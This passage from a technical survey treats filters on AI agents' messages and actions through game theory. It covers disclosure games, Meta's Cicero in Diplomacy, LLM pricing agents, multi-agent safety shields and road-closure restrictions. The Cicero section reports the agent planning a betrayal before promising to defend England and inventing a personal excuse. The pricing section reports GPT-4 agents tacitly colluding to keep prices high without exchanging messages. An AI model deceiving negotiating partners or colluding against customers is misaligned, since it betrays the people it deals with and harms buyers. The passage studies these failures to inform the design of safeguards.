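The proof assumes that the buyer responds sensibly to every report, including unexpected ones. Without this assumption, another Nash equilibrium exists in which the buyer ignores all claims and always pays 2, and sellers say nothing informative. That equilibrium depends on the buyer refusing to pay 3 even for a product proven to have quality 3, and this refusal is no more credible than the incumbent's threat of a price war in the entry game.

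Compared with unrestricted claims, the filter raises the price for quality 3 by 1 and lowers the price for quality 1 by 1. A seller that doesn't yet know its quality expects a price of 2 with or without the filter. The filter has to compare each claim with the facts, so it requires information that a check on wording doesn't.

### Disclosure costs and filter errors

Unravelling can stop early if proving a claim is expensive. If disclosure costs the seller less than 0.5, sellers with quality 2 or 3 still disclose. If it costs more than 1.5, no seller discloses, and the price returns to 2. Between those two costs, the result can depend on what the buyer expects. At a cost of 0.75, a seller with quality 2 keeps 1.25 by disclosing. Disclosure is then worthwhile if the buyer pays silent sellers 1, but not if it pays them 1.5. Either price can be part of an equilibrium, because each leads sellers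 to make the disclosures that justify it.

Missed lies weaken the filter in a different way. Suppose each false claim gets through with probability m, and the filter otherwise replaces it with silence. In one equilibrium, qualities 2 and 3 tell the truth and quality 1 always tries to claim 3. The buyer then pays

$$\frac{3+m}{1+m}$$

for a claim of 3, because some of the sellers who make it are lying. If m is 0.17, the share of dangerous actions that Anthropic's coding filter missed, that price is about 2.71.

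Silence is less suspicious when the filter blocks some true claims by mistake. If it blocks a quarter of them, some silent sellers have quality 2 or 3, so the buyer pays a silent seller 1.5 instead of 1. The table shows what each type of seller earns on average, assuming each seller makes one attempt.

| Filter | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
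| **Blocks exactly the false claims** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| **Misses 17% of false claims** | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| **Misses 50% of false claims** | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| **Also blocks 25% of true claims** | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of error help the worst seller at the expense of the best. Retries let many more lies through. If a seller can try ten times and each attempt has an independent 17 per cent chance of success, a lie eventually gets through about 84 per cent of the time. A seller with quality 1 then earns about 1.92 on average, almost as much as without a filter.

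The result also assumes that the buyer can tell when a seller is withholding something. If a quarter of sellers have no proof of their quality, they must stay silent whether their quality is high or low, and the buyer again pays 1.5 for silence. Milgrom points out this limit and also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's evidence. In one equilibrium of that model, the seller reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A filter that limits message length could have a similar effect.

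### Threats, promises and proposals

A filter on threats doesn't remove any equilibrium if the threats are cheap talk. In the entry game, an entrant that expects a price war stays out whether or not the incumbent announces one. In a repeated game, agents can also learn about a punishment by seeing it used. Blocking the announcement may still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because a new partner might not expect the punishment until it has defected once.

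Blocking a threat has a different effect if the threat is binding. Suppose the incumbent can sign a contract that forces it to fight if the entrant enters. The entrant then stays out and the incumbent earns 2, while without the contract the entrant enters and the incumbent earns 1. Signing changes what the incumbent can do later, so a filter that blocks it also removes the outcome in which the entrant stays out.

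The effect of blocking a promise depends on whether the promise is binding. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a nonbinding promise to cooperate isn't credible, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium whether or not a filter blocks the promise. If both players could sign a binding contract to cooperate, each would get a payoff of 3, and a filter that blocked the contract would reduce that payoff to 1.

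Promises can still help agents choose between equilibria even when they aren't binding. In the stag hunt, a player does better by choosing the risky action if it expects the other player to keep a promise to do the same. This may be why coordination failure disappeared in the experiments where both players could send messages. A filter that blocks such promises could leave both players at the safe equilibrium, where each gets 800 instead of 1,000.

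Proposals to coordinate can create equilibrium outcomes that a single round without messages doesn't have. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players can simulate a coin toss by exchanging messages. They simultaneously say "heads" or "tails", each choosing at random. If the words match, both go to Bach, and otherwise both go to Stravinsky. Neither player can change the odds alone. Each earns 1.5 on average, and no equilibrium without messages gives both players 1.5.

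Blocking every message removes this outcome from a single round, unless both players can see some other random event. The outcome remains possible if the filter blocks only the words "heads" and "tails", because the players can use any other two phrases once they agree on the rule. If they meet repeatedly, they can alternate between the two concerts and get close to the same average payoff without messages.

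### Cicero's message filters

Meta's Cicero is an early example of an agent that filtered its own messages while negotiating with people. It played the ordinary version of Diplomacy, in which players make private, nonbinding agreements and then move at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 online games and averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. A planning program chose moves for Cicero and the player it was talking to, a language model wrote messages to match, and several filters then checked each message.

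| Filter | What it was meant to remove | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonsense** | Contradictions, wrong facts and other language-model errors | Removed 53% of messages in tournament games |
| **Plan consistency** | Messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely | Removed about 19% of messages in live games |
| **Value** | Messages likely to make the recipient play in a way that hurt Cicero | Designed to apply about 15% of the time, removing the worst three of eight candidates |
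| **Offensive language** | Insults and abuse | Triggered by 3 of about 1,300 messages |

The plan-consistency filter worked somewhat like the filter on false claims, but it compared messages with Cicero's current plan. In a test with only 20 mismatches, it caught 65 per cent. The value filter, by contrast, often withheld true statements. Cicero based its messages on the moves it intended to make, so without this filter it might have told an opponent where it was about to attack.

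Together, these filters made Cicero more consistent but allowed it to stay silent about hostile plans. If its opponents had known this, they could have treated silence about a border as a warning, just as the buyer treats a silent seller as having quality 1. They weren't even told they were playing against an AI, so they had little reason to draw that inference.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero hadn't changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before making the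 promise.

They also describe how Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's designers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such invented claims, including claims about its personal life, but a list of phrases can't cover every way to make them.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened in 24 new games against people who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero broke a commitment to a human in 0.76 per cent of its messages, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5 per cent of theirs. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real. Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did, but more often than its designers' description might suggest.

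Although Cicero was relatively reliable, players didn't trust it more. They thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They marked 3.7 per cent of all the messages they sent as lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent as lies to other humans. Filtering out false statements helps an agent only if its listeners know about the filter and believe it works.

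Messages also had little effect on Cicero's results. When copies of Cicero played each other, the best form of communication gained them an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of a middling country gained them 2.8. Stricter message filters might therefore have made Cicero more honest without changing who won, though Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't test the filters separately.

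### Pricing agents that never exchange a message

A company might use a message filter to stop pricing agents from agreeing to charge customers more. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes overt coordination, in which sellers discuss their plans, from tacit coordination, in which they signal their plans without discussing them explicitly. A filter on collusive language targets overt coordination, so its value depends partly on how well agents can coordinate tacitly.

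Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with two firms that each let a separate GPT-4 agent set their price for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for itself. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. With production costs of 1 per unit and prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm sold

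$$q_1=\frac{100\,e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

In the one-period equilibrium, both firms charge 1.473 and earn about 22 each. If both charge 1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit, they earn about 34 each. A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.925 can earn about 41 for one period. If the rival responds by charging 1.473 from then on, undercutting doesn't pay when the discount factor is at least about 0.39. The high price can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game without messages, supported by the same kind of punishment as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

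Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added a warning against undermining profitability, while the second mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Both prompts led to prices above the single-period equilibrium, and the first led to profits close to the joint maximum. The 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

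The agents' behaviour was consistent with punishment through prices. When one cut its price, the other tended to respond by keeping its own price lower for several periods. Some agents also wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset past runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

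A filter on messages between the agents would have had nothing to block in this experiment. A filter on their private notes might have had some effect, since the notes influenced prices. But only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans used the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", and an agent could express the same concern in other words. The experiment also shows that adding such a sentence raises prices, but not that deleting one would lower them.

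*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices in markets with only language-model agents range from near-monopoly levels to the single-period equilibrium, depending on how the agents are set up. Prices were lower when agents received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a patient agent with one told to maximise only its immediate profit made high prices harder to sustain, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

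Filters on collusive language may still be useful despite these results, because messages could help agents choose a price or recover after a price war, especially in markets with many firms. Measuring this effect would require comparing the same agents with and without messages. A filter that blocks only messages about prices could miss other forms of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them.

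*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared ways to lower prices when agents can't communicate. It repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect than they did. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the single-period equilibrium price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the price that maximises joint profit. With the second prompt, the average price was below the single-period equilibrium.

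Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered prices, but some stayed above the equilibrium. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the equilibrium when the agents were given the first prompt. Adding a third firm that set its prices at random had the largest effect and pushed prices below the equilibrium calculated for that market. The study is small and uses one model, but its results fit the theory. The agents were coordinating through prices, so reducing their profits from high prices worked better than changing their instructions.

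## What if the filter's verdict depends on what other agents do?

A spending cap blocks the same payments whatever the seller does. Many safety rules for groups of agents instead forbid combinations of actions. If two robots may not enter a doorway together, each can safely enter only while the other waits, so each robot's allowed actions depend on what the other does.

### Equilibria under a shared limit

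In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each agent's choice is permitted given what the others are doing, and no agent can gain by switching alone to another permitted choice. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) traces games with linked constraints to work by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in 1954 and J. B. Rosen in 1965. In Rosen's version, all agents share one limit, as they would under a group safety rule. His proof that an equilibrium exists requires the permitted combinations of choices to form a convex set. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (2023) shows that his theorem follows from Arrow and Debreu's.

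Suppose two agents choose speeds x and y between 0 and 1, and each agent's payoff is its own speed. Without a filter, both choose 1. Now suppose a filter requires x + y ≤ 1. Each agent's best permitted speed is then 1 minus the other's speed, so the equilibria are all the pairs of speeds that add up to exactly 1. At any lower total, either agent could gain by speeding up. The filter replaces one equilibrium with infinitely many, and the agents disagree about which is best. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that games with shared constraints usually have several equilibria.

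The definition doesn't cover what happens if both agents ask for a speed of 1. A working filter needs a tie-breaking rule for those requests, and that rule turns the problem into an ordinary game in which agents choose what to request.

| If requests add up to more than 1 | Equilibrium speeds |
|---|---|
| Serve the first request, then give the other agent what is left | (1, 0) |
| Scale both requests down by the same factor | (0.5, 0.5) |
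| Refuse both requests | Any pair that adds up to 1, or (0, 0) |

Under the first rule, being first is worth a full unit of payoff, so agents have a reason to send requests before they need the room or to pay for a faster connection.

Scaling both requests down removes that incentive but gives agents a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the first agent wants a speed of exactly 0.3 and the second wants to go as fast as possible. If they request 0.3 and 1, the first gets 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, but it could get 0.3 by requesting about 0.43. A filter could avoid this by guaranteeing each agent up to 0.5 and giving any unused part to the other. The first agent would then get 0.3 by asking for 0.3, and the second would get 0.7.

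Rosen proposed a way to select among the equilibria. An agent's multiplier on the shared limit is the payoff it would gain per unit if the limit were loosened slightly for it. In a normalised equilibrium, these multipliers are in a fixed ratio, usually 1 to 1. This rules out no equilibria in the speed example, because both multipliers can equal 1 at every equilibrium. But suppose extra speed becomes less valuable as an agent goes faster, so that the payoffs are 2x − x² and 2y − y². The multipliers are then 2(1 − x) and 2(1 − y), which are equal at only one equilibrium, (0.5, 0.5).

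If we triple the second agent's payoff at every speed, the set of equilibria stays the same but the normalised one moves to (0.25, 0.75). The method therefore depends on comparing payoffs between agents, and it favours an agent that reports larger payoffs. According to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), equal multipliers have become the standard choice, and many papers assume them without saying so. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) says that the resulting equilibrium is easier to compute but isn't always clearly better than the others. If an analysis reports a single equilibrium, this convention may be the reason, and a filter with a different tie-breaking rule could lead the agents to a different equilibrium.

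### One shield or several

The two robots at the doorway have four possible combinations of actions, and only the one where both enter is unsafe. A central shield receives both proposed actions, so it can block only that combination. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built such shields, which correct an unsafe combination by changing as few agents' actions as possible. The shields also penalise each agent whose action they change, to help that agent learn.

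This rule doesn't always determine who gives way. Suppose two neighbouring robots in a corridor each try to move into the other's cell. The shield can turn either one around so that both move in the same direction. Either correction changes one action. If the shield always turns the same robot, only that robot receives the penalty, and it may learn to yield.

In four small grid mazes with two agents, the central shield prevented every collision, and in three of them the agents also earned more reward than without it. But the computation needed for such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute one for more than two agents in these mazes.

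They therefore also tested factored shields, each of which watches one area and coordinates with its neighbours when an agent crosses a border. With four agents and 20,000 training episodes, factored shields prevented all collisions in two navigation tasks, compared with about 207 and 14,419 collisions without shields. But factored shields are more cautious at the borders. In one of the mazes, average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that factored shields can reject valid moves at borders and leave agents stuck, and proposes shields that adapt to avoid this.

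Central and factored shields both need communication. If each robot has its own mask and can't communicate, every combination of actions that the masks allow must be safe. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) derives such masks from a central shield. Its algorithm starts with one safe combination and adds actions one at a time, as long as every resulting combination is still safe. Suppose that at the doorway it starts with the first robot entering and the second waiting. It can also let the first robot wait, but it can't let the second enter, because the two might then enter together. The first robot therefore has right of way, but only because the algorithm started with that robot entering instead of the second.

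The starting combination is arbitrary, so a programming detail can decide which agent benefits. In the speed example, separate masks would have to cap the two speeds at fixed values that add up to at most 1, and choosing those caps amounts to choosing an equilibrium in advance.

A more cautious design permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show that in a game like the doorway, both agents can then do only the equivalent of waiting. They propose a contract in which each agent's mask enforces a guarantee that the other masks can assume. In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The third agent's mask can allow the run only because the other masks keep the first two agents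 on their plates.

A computer checks each contract before training. A learning algorithm then tries the safe ones and favours those that earn the team more. This works for a team with a common goal, but agents with separate goals would each prefer the contract that gives them right of way.

Promises can also make shields much faster to compute. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a line of cars in which each car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead. A car can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to control its distance. If the car behind promises not to hit it, the car can have its own shield. For two controlled cars, computing a central shield took 78 minutes, while computing separate shields took 3 seconds. The promises must be ordered so that no two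 cars' safety guarantees depend on each other. Adalat and colleagues avoid this restriction by checking all the promises together.

Shields that prevent every collision can differ greatly in how much they let agents do. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested two designs on a 4 × 4 grid, with two agents that moved at random and could see two cells in each direction. Without a shield, the agents collided in 73 per cent of runs. Neither shield allowed any collisions, but both agents reached their targets in only 5 per cent of runs with the cautious shield, compared with 93 per cent with the less cautious one. When the agents couldn't see their surroundings, the less cautious shield failed to find a safe action in about a third of runs.

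| Design | What it permits at the doorway | What its guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Central shield** | Everything except both entering | It can see and overrule both agents |
| **Factored shields** | The same, within one area | They can overrule every agent in their area and coordinate at borders |
| **Separate masks without promises** | Only both waiting | Its model covers anything the other agent might do |
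| **Separate masks with right of way or a contract** | Both waiting, or the favoured agent entering alone | Every agent obeys its own mask |

### Agents without shields

Most of these guarantees stop applying if some agents have no shield. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) state that they assume all agents follow the protocol they design. If the first robot has right of way and an unshielded second robot enters anyway, the two collide even though the first obeyed its mask.

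A designer can instead treat unshielded agents as part of an environment that may do anything, as Alshiekh and colleagues do for a single shielded agent. The guarantee then holds only if the shielded agents can stay safe on their own. A robot can do this by waiting outside the doorway, but a car can't always stop the car behind from hitting it. Chatterji and Acar use probabilistic shields, partly to steer agents towards cooperation. These shields guarantee greater safety only in expectation, not at every step.

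Shielding only some agents also changes who benefits. If only the first agent's filter enforces x + y ≤ 1, the second chooses a speed of 1 and leaves the first with 0. This is the only equilibrium, and the filtered agent is in the same position as the car in the road-crossing game. An agent that can choose whether to use the shared filter therefore has a reason to let the other agent use it instead.

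### Two cautious controllers can stop each other

Suppose two robots face each other in a narrow corridor, and each wants to drive past at 1 metre per second. Let h be the distance between them, in metres, beyond the minimum that safety requires. A filter limits their combined approach speed to h metres per second, so they have to slow down as they get closer. Engineers call a measure like h a control barrier function. If h starts at 1 and the robots use all the speed the filter permits, h shrinks at a rate equal to its own value:

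$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h,\qquad h(t)=e^{-t}.$$

After five seconds, h is about 7 millimetres and the robots have almost stopped. Dividing the permitted speed differently between them doesn't help, because one has to back up before either can pass. This is a deadlock, in which each robot's caution keeps the other from its goal.

*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that for robots with this kind of controller, deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, like the standstill at h = 0. A small random push could get the robots moving again, but *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) warns that it could also violate the safety limit. The paper proposes a controller that detects the deadlock and rotates the robots around each other at a safe distance until they swap places.

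Other methods try to prevent the standstill. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects potential deadlocks by measuring how symmetrically two robots approach each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a matrix to set how robots yield to one another and derives conditions on the matrix that rule out deadlock.

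When engineers call a standstill like this an equilibrium, they mean a rest point, where the controllers no longer produce any motion. A rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium, and agents in a Nash equilibrium may keep moving.

The doorway example shows the difference. Suppose getting through in the first round is worth 1 to each robot, and each round of delay multiplies this by 0.9. In each round, a robot either tries to enter or stands aside. If both try, the filter stops both. If only one tries, it gets through and the other follows in the next round. If both robots always try to enter, the filter keeps them at rest forever and each gets 0. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either robot could get 0.9 by standing aside once. If one robot tries to enter and the other stands aside, both get through, and this is a Nash equilibrium.

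Strategic agents can still waste time. The doorway game also has a symmetric equilibrium in which each robot tries to enter with a probability of about 0.64 per round until one succeeds. Neither gets through in about 54 per cent of those rounds, and each robot's expected payoff is about 0.85. Both robots would do better under a fixed right of way, since even the one that always yields gets 0.9.

Shield designers also use the word deadlock for a state in which an agent has no permitted action. Melcer and colleagues (2024) describe two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the design fixes the first agent's action, the second needs a different action in each state but doesn't know which state it is in, so no action is safe. If the design fixes the second agent's action instead, the first can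 choose a safe action in each state.

### Limits on long-run averages

Some limits, such as those on energy use or delay, apply to an average rather than to each step. A constrained Markov game models several agents with such limits. The next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, and each agent tries to minimise its costs while keeping other costs within its limits. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) uses long-run averages, while *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) gives earlier costs more weight. In both papers, a Nash equilibrium means that no agent can lower its costs by changing its policy without breaking one of its limits.

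*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* reports a proof by Eitan Altman and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, such games have an equilibrium in which each agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) assumes that each agent can meet its own limits whatever the others do. This assumption can fail in practice. For example, if one agent has to keep the noise in a room below some level, another agent could exceed that level alone.

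Suppose the doorway is wide enough for two robots to enter together, but they may do so in at most 10 per cent of rounds. Each robot gets a payoff of 1 whenever it enters. If they enter independently with probabilities p and q, the limit is pq ≤ 0.1. Every pair with pq = 0.1 is an equilibrium, because neither robot can enter more often without breaking the limit. One robot could always enter while the other enters 10 per cent of the time, or each could enter about 32 per cent of the time. As with the speeds, the limit alone doesn't determine how often each robot enters.

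The permitted pairs also don't form a convex set, so Rosen's existence proof doesn't apply to them. The pairs (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both satisfy the limit, but their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), would make the robots enter together in about 30 per cent of rounds. If the robots instead alternate between the two pairs, they enter together in only 10 per cent of rounds and each still enters 55 per cent of the time. This coordination gives each robot a much higher payoff than the 0.32 it gets in the symmetric equilibrium.

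Training with penalties may not find a good way to share the limit. Suppose each robot loses λ whenever both enter. If λ is below 1, both always enter, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, then in the only equilibria without randomisation, one robot always enters and the other never does, which leaves the 10 per cent allowance unused. A penalty of about 3.2 makes the symmetric pair an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If one robot enters slightly more often, the other gains by entering less, and the first then gains by entering still more.

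These equilibria are easier to compute and learn in some classes of game than in others. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* turns the search for equilibria in some constrained games into an optimisation problem. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) addresses learning in potential games, where a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. The doorway with the 10 per cent limit is a simple example, with p + q as that function. A method guaranteed only to reach some Nash equilibrium could end at any pair with pq = 0.1, including one where the first robot enters ten times as often as the second.

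## Can restricting every agent make the group better off?

The shared limits discussed so far keep agents out of states that none of them wants, such as a collision. Restricting every agent can also raise all their payoffs when it blocks an action that each of them would otherwise choose, and the standard example is closing a road.

### Closing a road

Suppose 20 cars drive from the same start to the same destination, through either an eastern or a western junction. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 25 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the eastern route and second on the western route. If ten cars take each route, every trip lasts 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. This is an equilibrium, because a car that switched routes would take 36 minutes.

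Now suppose the city opens a link from the eastern junction to the western one that takes no time to cross. Cars can then use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 20 minutes, so taking the link is faster for each car whatever the others do. All 20 cars use it, and every trip lasts 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Closing the link shortens every trip by five minutes.

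Dietrich Braess described this effect, now known as Braess's paradox, in 1968. With the link open, the cars are in a 20-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Closing the link helps because it removes the strictly dominant action.

In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) let a learning program close roads in a simulated network of this shape. The program observed the travel time on each road and learned to close the middle one, which cut the average trip from about 17 time steps to about 15.

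The best road closure can depend on where the cars are going. Oesterle combined two such networks and calculated travel times for two cases, one with all cars travelling between one pair of places and the other with all cars travelling between a different pair.

| Roads closed | Trip between first pair | Trip between second pair |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17 | 25 |
| **Middle road** | 15 | 26 |
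| **Middle road and one other** | 18 | 24 |

Each closure helps one group of travellers and would slow down the other, so a permanent closure may become harmful when traffic changes.

Tolls are an alternative to closures. In a random network of 59 junctions, Oesterle found that closing one road cut travel times by about 3 per cent, and so did charging tolls that rose with congestion. But with tolls, drivers who cared more about money had longer trips, while the closure affected all drivers about equally. Oesterle had searched for a network in which closing a road would help, so this result doesn't show how often closures are useful.

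### A cap that helps sellers and hurts buyers

A restriction that helps the agents can hurt people outside the game. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If one firm produces q, the other earns the most by producing 60 − q/2, so in equilibrium each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

Now suppose a filter stops both firms' agents from producing more than 30. A firm whose rival produces 30 would like to produce 45, so both produce as much as the cap allows. The price rises to 60, and each firm earns 1,800. A cartel would choose the same total output of 60 units, because that maximises the firms' joint profit.

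The table also shows the buyers' gain, which is the total value of the goods to their buyers minus the total the buyers pay.

| Filter | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| **At most 30** | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| **At least 50** | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The cap gives the firms 400 more in total and costs the buyers 1,400. Requiring each firm to produce at least 50 has the opposite effect, and the buyers gain more than the firms lose. A designer therefore has to decide whose payoffs count before calling a restriction on every agent beneficial.

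### Searching for the best common restriction

In *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon (2022) look for the best restriction that is the same for every agent. Without that condition, a designer could leave each agent a single action and dictate the outcome. They judge a restriction by the resulting equilibrium that is worst for the group, because the designer can't choose which equilibrium the agents will reach.

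The algorithm assumes that each action is a number from a range, such as a quantity or a speed, and that a restriction removes intervals from that range. It also assumes that every restricted game has an equilibrium without randomisation, and that a subroutine can find the worst such equilibrium.

The algorithm starts with the full range and finds the worst equilibrium. For each action that the agents use in this equilibrium, it tries removing a small interval around that action. It repeats this for each resulting restriction until no actions are left, then returns the best restriction it found. It can skip any restriction that leaves all the actions in the worst equilibrium available, because that equilibrium would remain. In the worst case, the number of restrictions to check still grows exponentially with the length of the range, but in tests on the market game it grew only with the square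 of the length.

In those tests, the algorithm raised the firms' profits by about 12.5 per cent, the same proportion as the increase from 1,600 to 1,800, by forbidding about a quarter of the possible outputs. It also came close to the theoretical optimum in a version of Braess's paradox in which two players each divide their traffic between routes.

For the market with a price of 120 minus total output, Oesterle and Sharon's formula for the best restriction forbids only outputs between 30 and 60. A firm whose rival produces 30 earns 1,800 by producing either 30 or 60, so it gains nothing by switching to 60. But if the filter allows exactly 60, another equilibrium has one firm producing 60 and the other 30. Their joint profit is then 2,700, less than the 3,200 they would earn without a filter. Extending the ban slightly beyond 60 removes this equilibrium. A filter that forbids as little as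 possible can therefore be more fragile than a plain cap.

The method also requires the designer to know the payoffs in advance. Even then, restricting every agent in the same way can't always help. Consider a game adapted from an example by Oesterle, in which two agents each choose b or c. Both get 4 if they choose c, and both get 2 if they choose b. If they choose differently, the agent that chose b gets 3 and the other gets 6. Since c strictly dominates b, both choose c, for a total of 8. The highest total, 9, requires different choices. Forbidding b for both changes nothing, and forbidding c for both lowers the total to 4. Forbidding c for only one agent raises the total to 9 but lowers that agent's payoff from 4 to 3.

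Oesterle's thesis extends the search to agents in changing situations. A separate program, called a restrictor, observes the system and sets which actions each agent may take at each step. It can revise these limits as it learns how the agents respond. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* describes software that implements this approach by treating the restrictor as an additional player, and that extends action masks to continuous actions. If agents learn how the restrictor reacts, they may change their behaviour to get looser limits.

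In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described social laws, which designers set before the agents start. These laws forbid certain actions in certain situations so that programs written by different people can coexist. If all robots in a warehouse keep to the right, for example, they don't have to negotiate whenever two of them meet. A useful law prevents conflicts but still lets every agent reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

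Choosing which roads to close is also hard. Oesterle cites Tim Roughgarden's proof that no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network can always keep travel time below the shortest achievable time multiplied by half the number of junctions. With 20 junctions, such an algorithm can't guarantee better than ten times the shortest achievable time. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. These results describe worst cases, and small networks like the one with 20 cars are easy to solve.

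### Giving up actions in turn

Agents can also restrict themselves without an outside designer. *Disarmament Games* (Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns committing never to use certain actions. The following game shows why taking turns matters.

| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: T** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: M** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: B** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

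B strictly dominates the row player's other actions, and R strictly dominates L, so both players get 2. Neither player can get more by committing alone, because whatever one commits to, the other still plays its dominant action, and the player who committed gets at most 2.

Now let the row player give up B first. If neither player gave up anything else, the column player would still choose R, the row player would choose M, and each would get only 1. But the column player can do better by giving up R. The row player's best response to L is then T, because B is no longer available, and both get 3. The row player can foresee this, so it is willing to give up B. The order matters, because if the column player gave up R first, the row player would keep B and get 4, and the column player would get nothing.

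This kind of exchange doesn't work in the two-action Prisoner's Dilemma, because once one player has given up defection, the other has no reason to do the same. Deng and Conitzer show that players can reach a much wider range of outcomes if they can give up particular mixtures of actions as well as single actions. This lets them proceed in small steps, so each player risks less at each step if the other stops.

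When players can give up only single actions, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, even for a fixed number of rounds. In *Disarmament Games with Resource* (2018), Deng and Conitzer let players give up resources instead, which removes every action that uses them. This is more like a filter that takes a tool away from an AI agent, which rules out every plan that depends on the tool.

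### Improvements that don't depend on equilibrium selection

In the disarmament example, each stage has a single equilibrium, so the players can predict what follows. If a game has several equilibria, a restriction might help in one and hurt in another. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that makes at least one outcome better and leaves no player worse off, whichever outcome they would otherwise have reached. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies when players can achieve this by giving up actions.

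A guarantee of this kind requires some link between how players behave in the original game and in the changed one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make two assumptions:

- Removing a strictly dominated action doesn't change how the players play.
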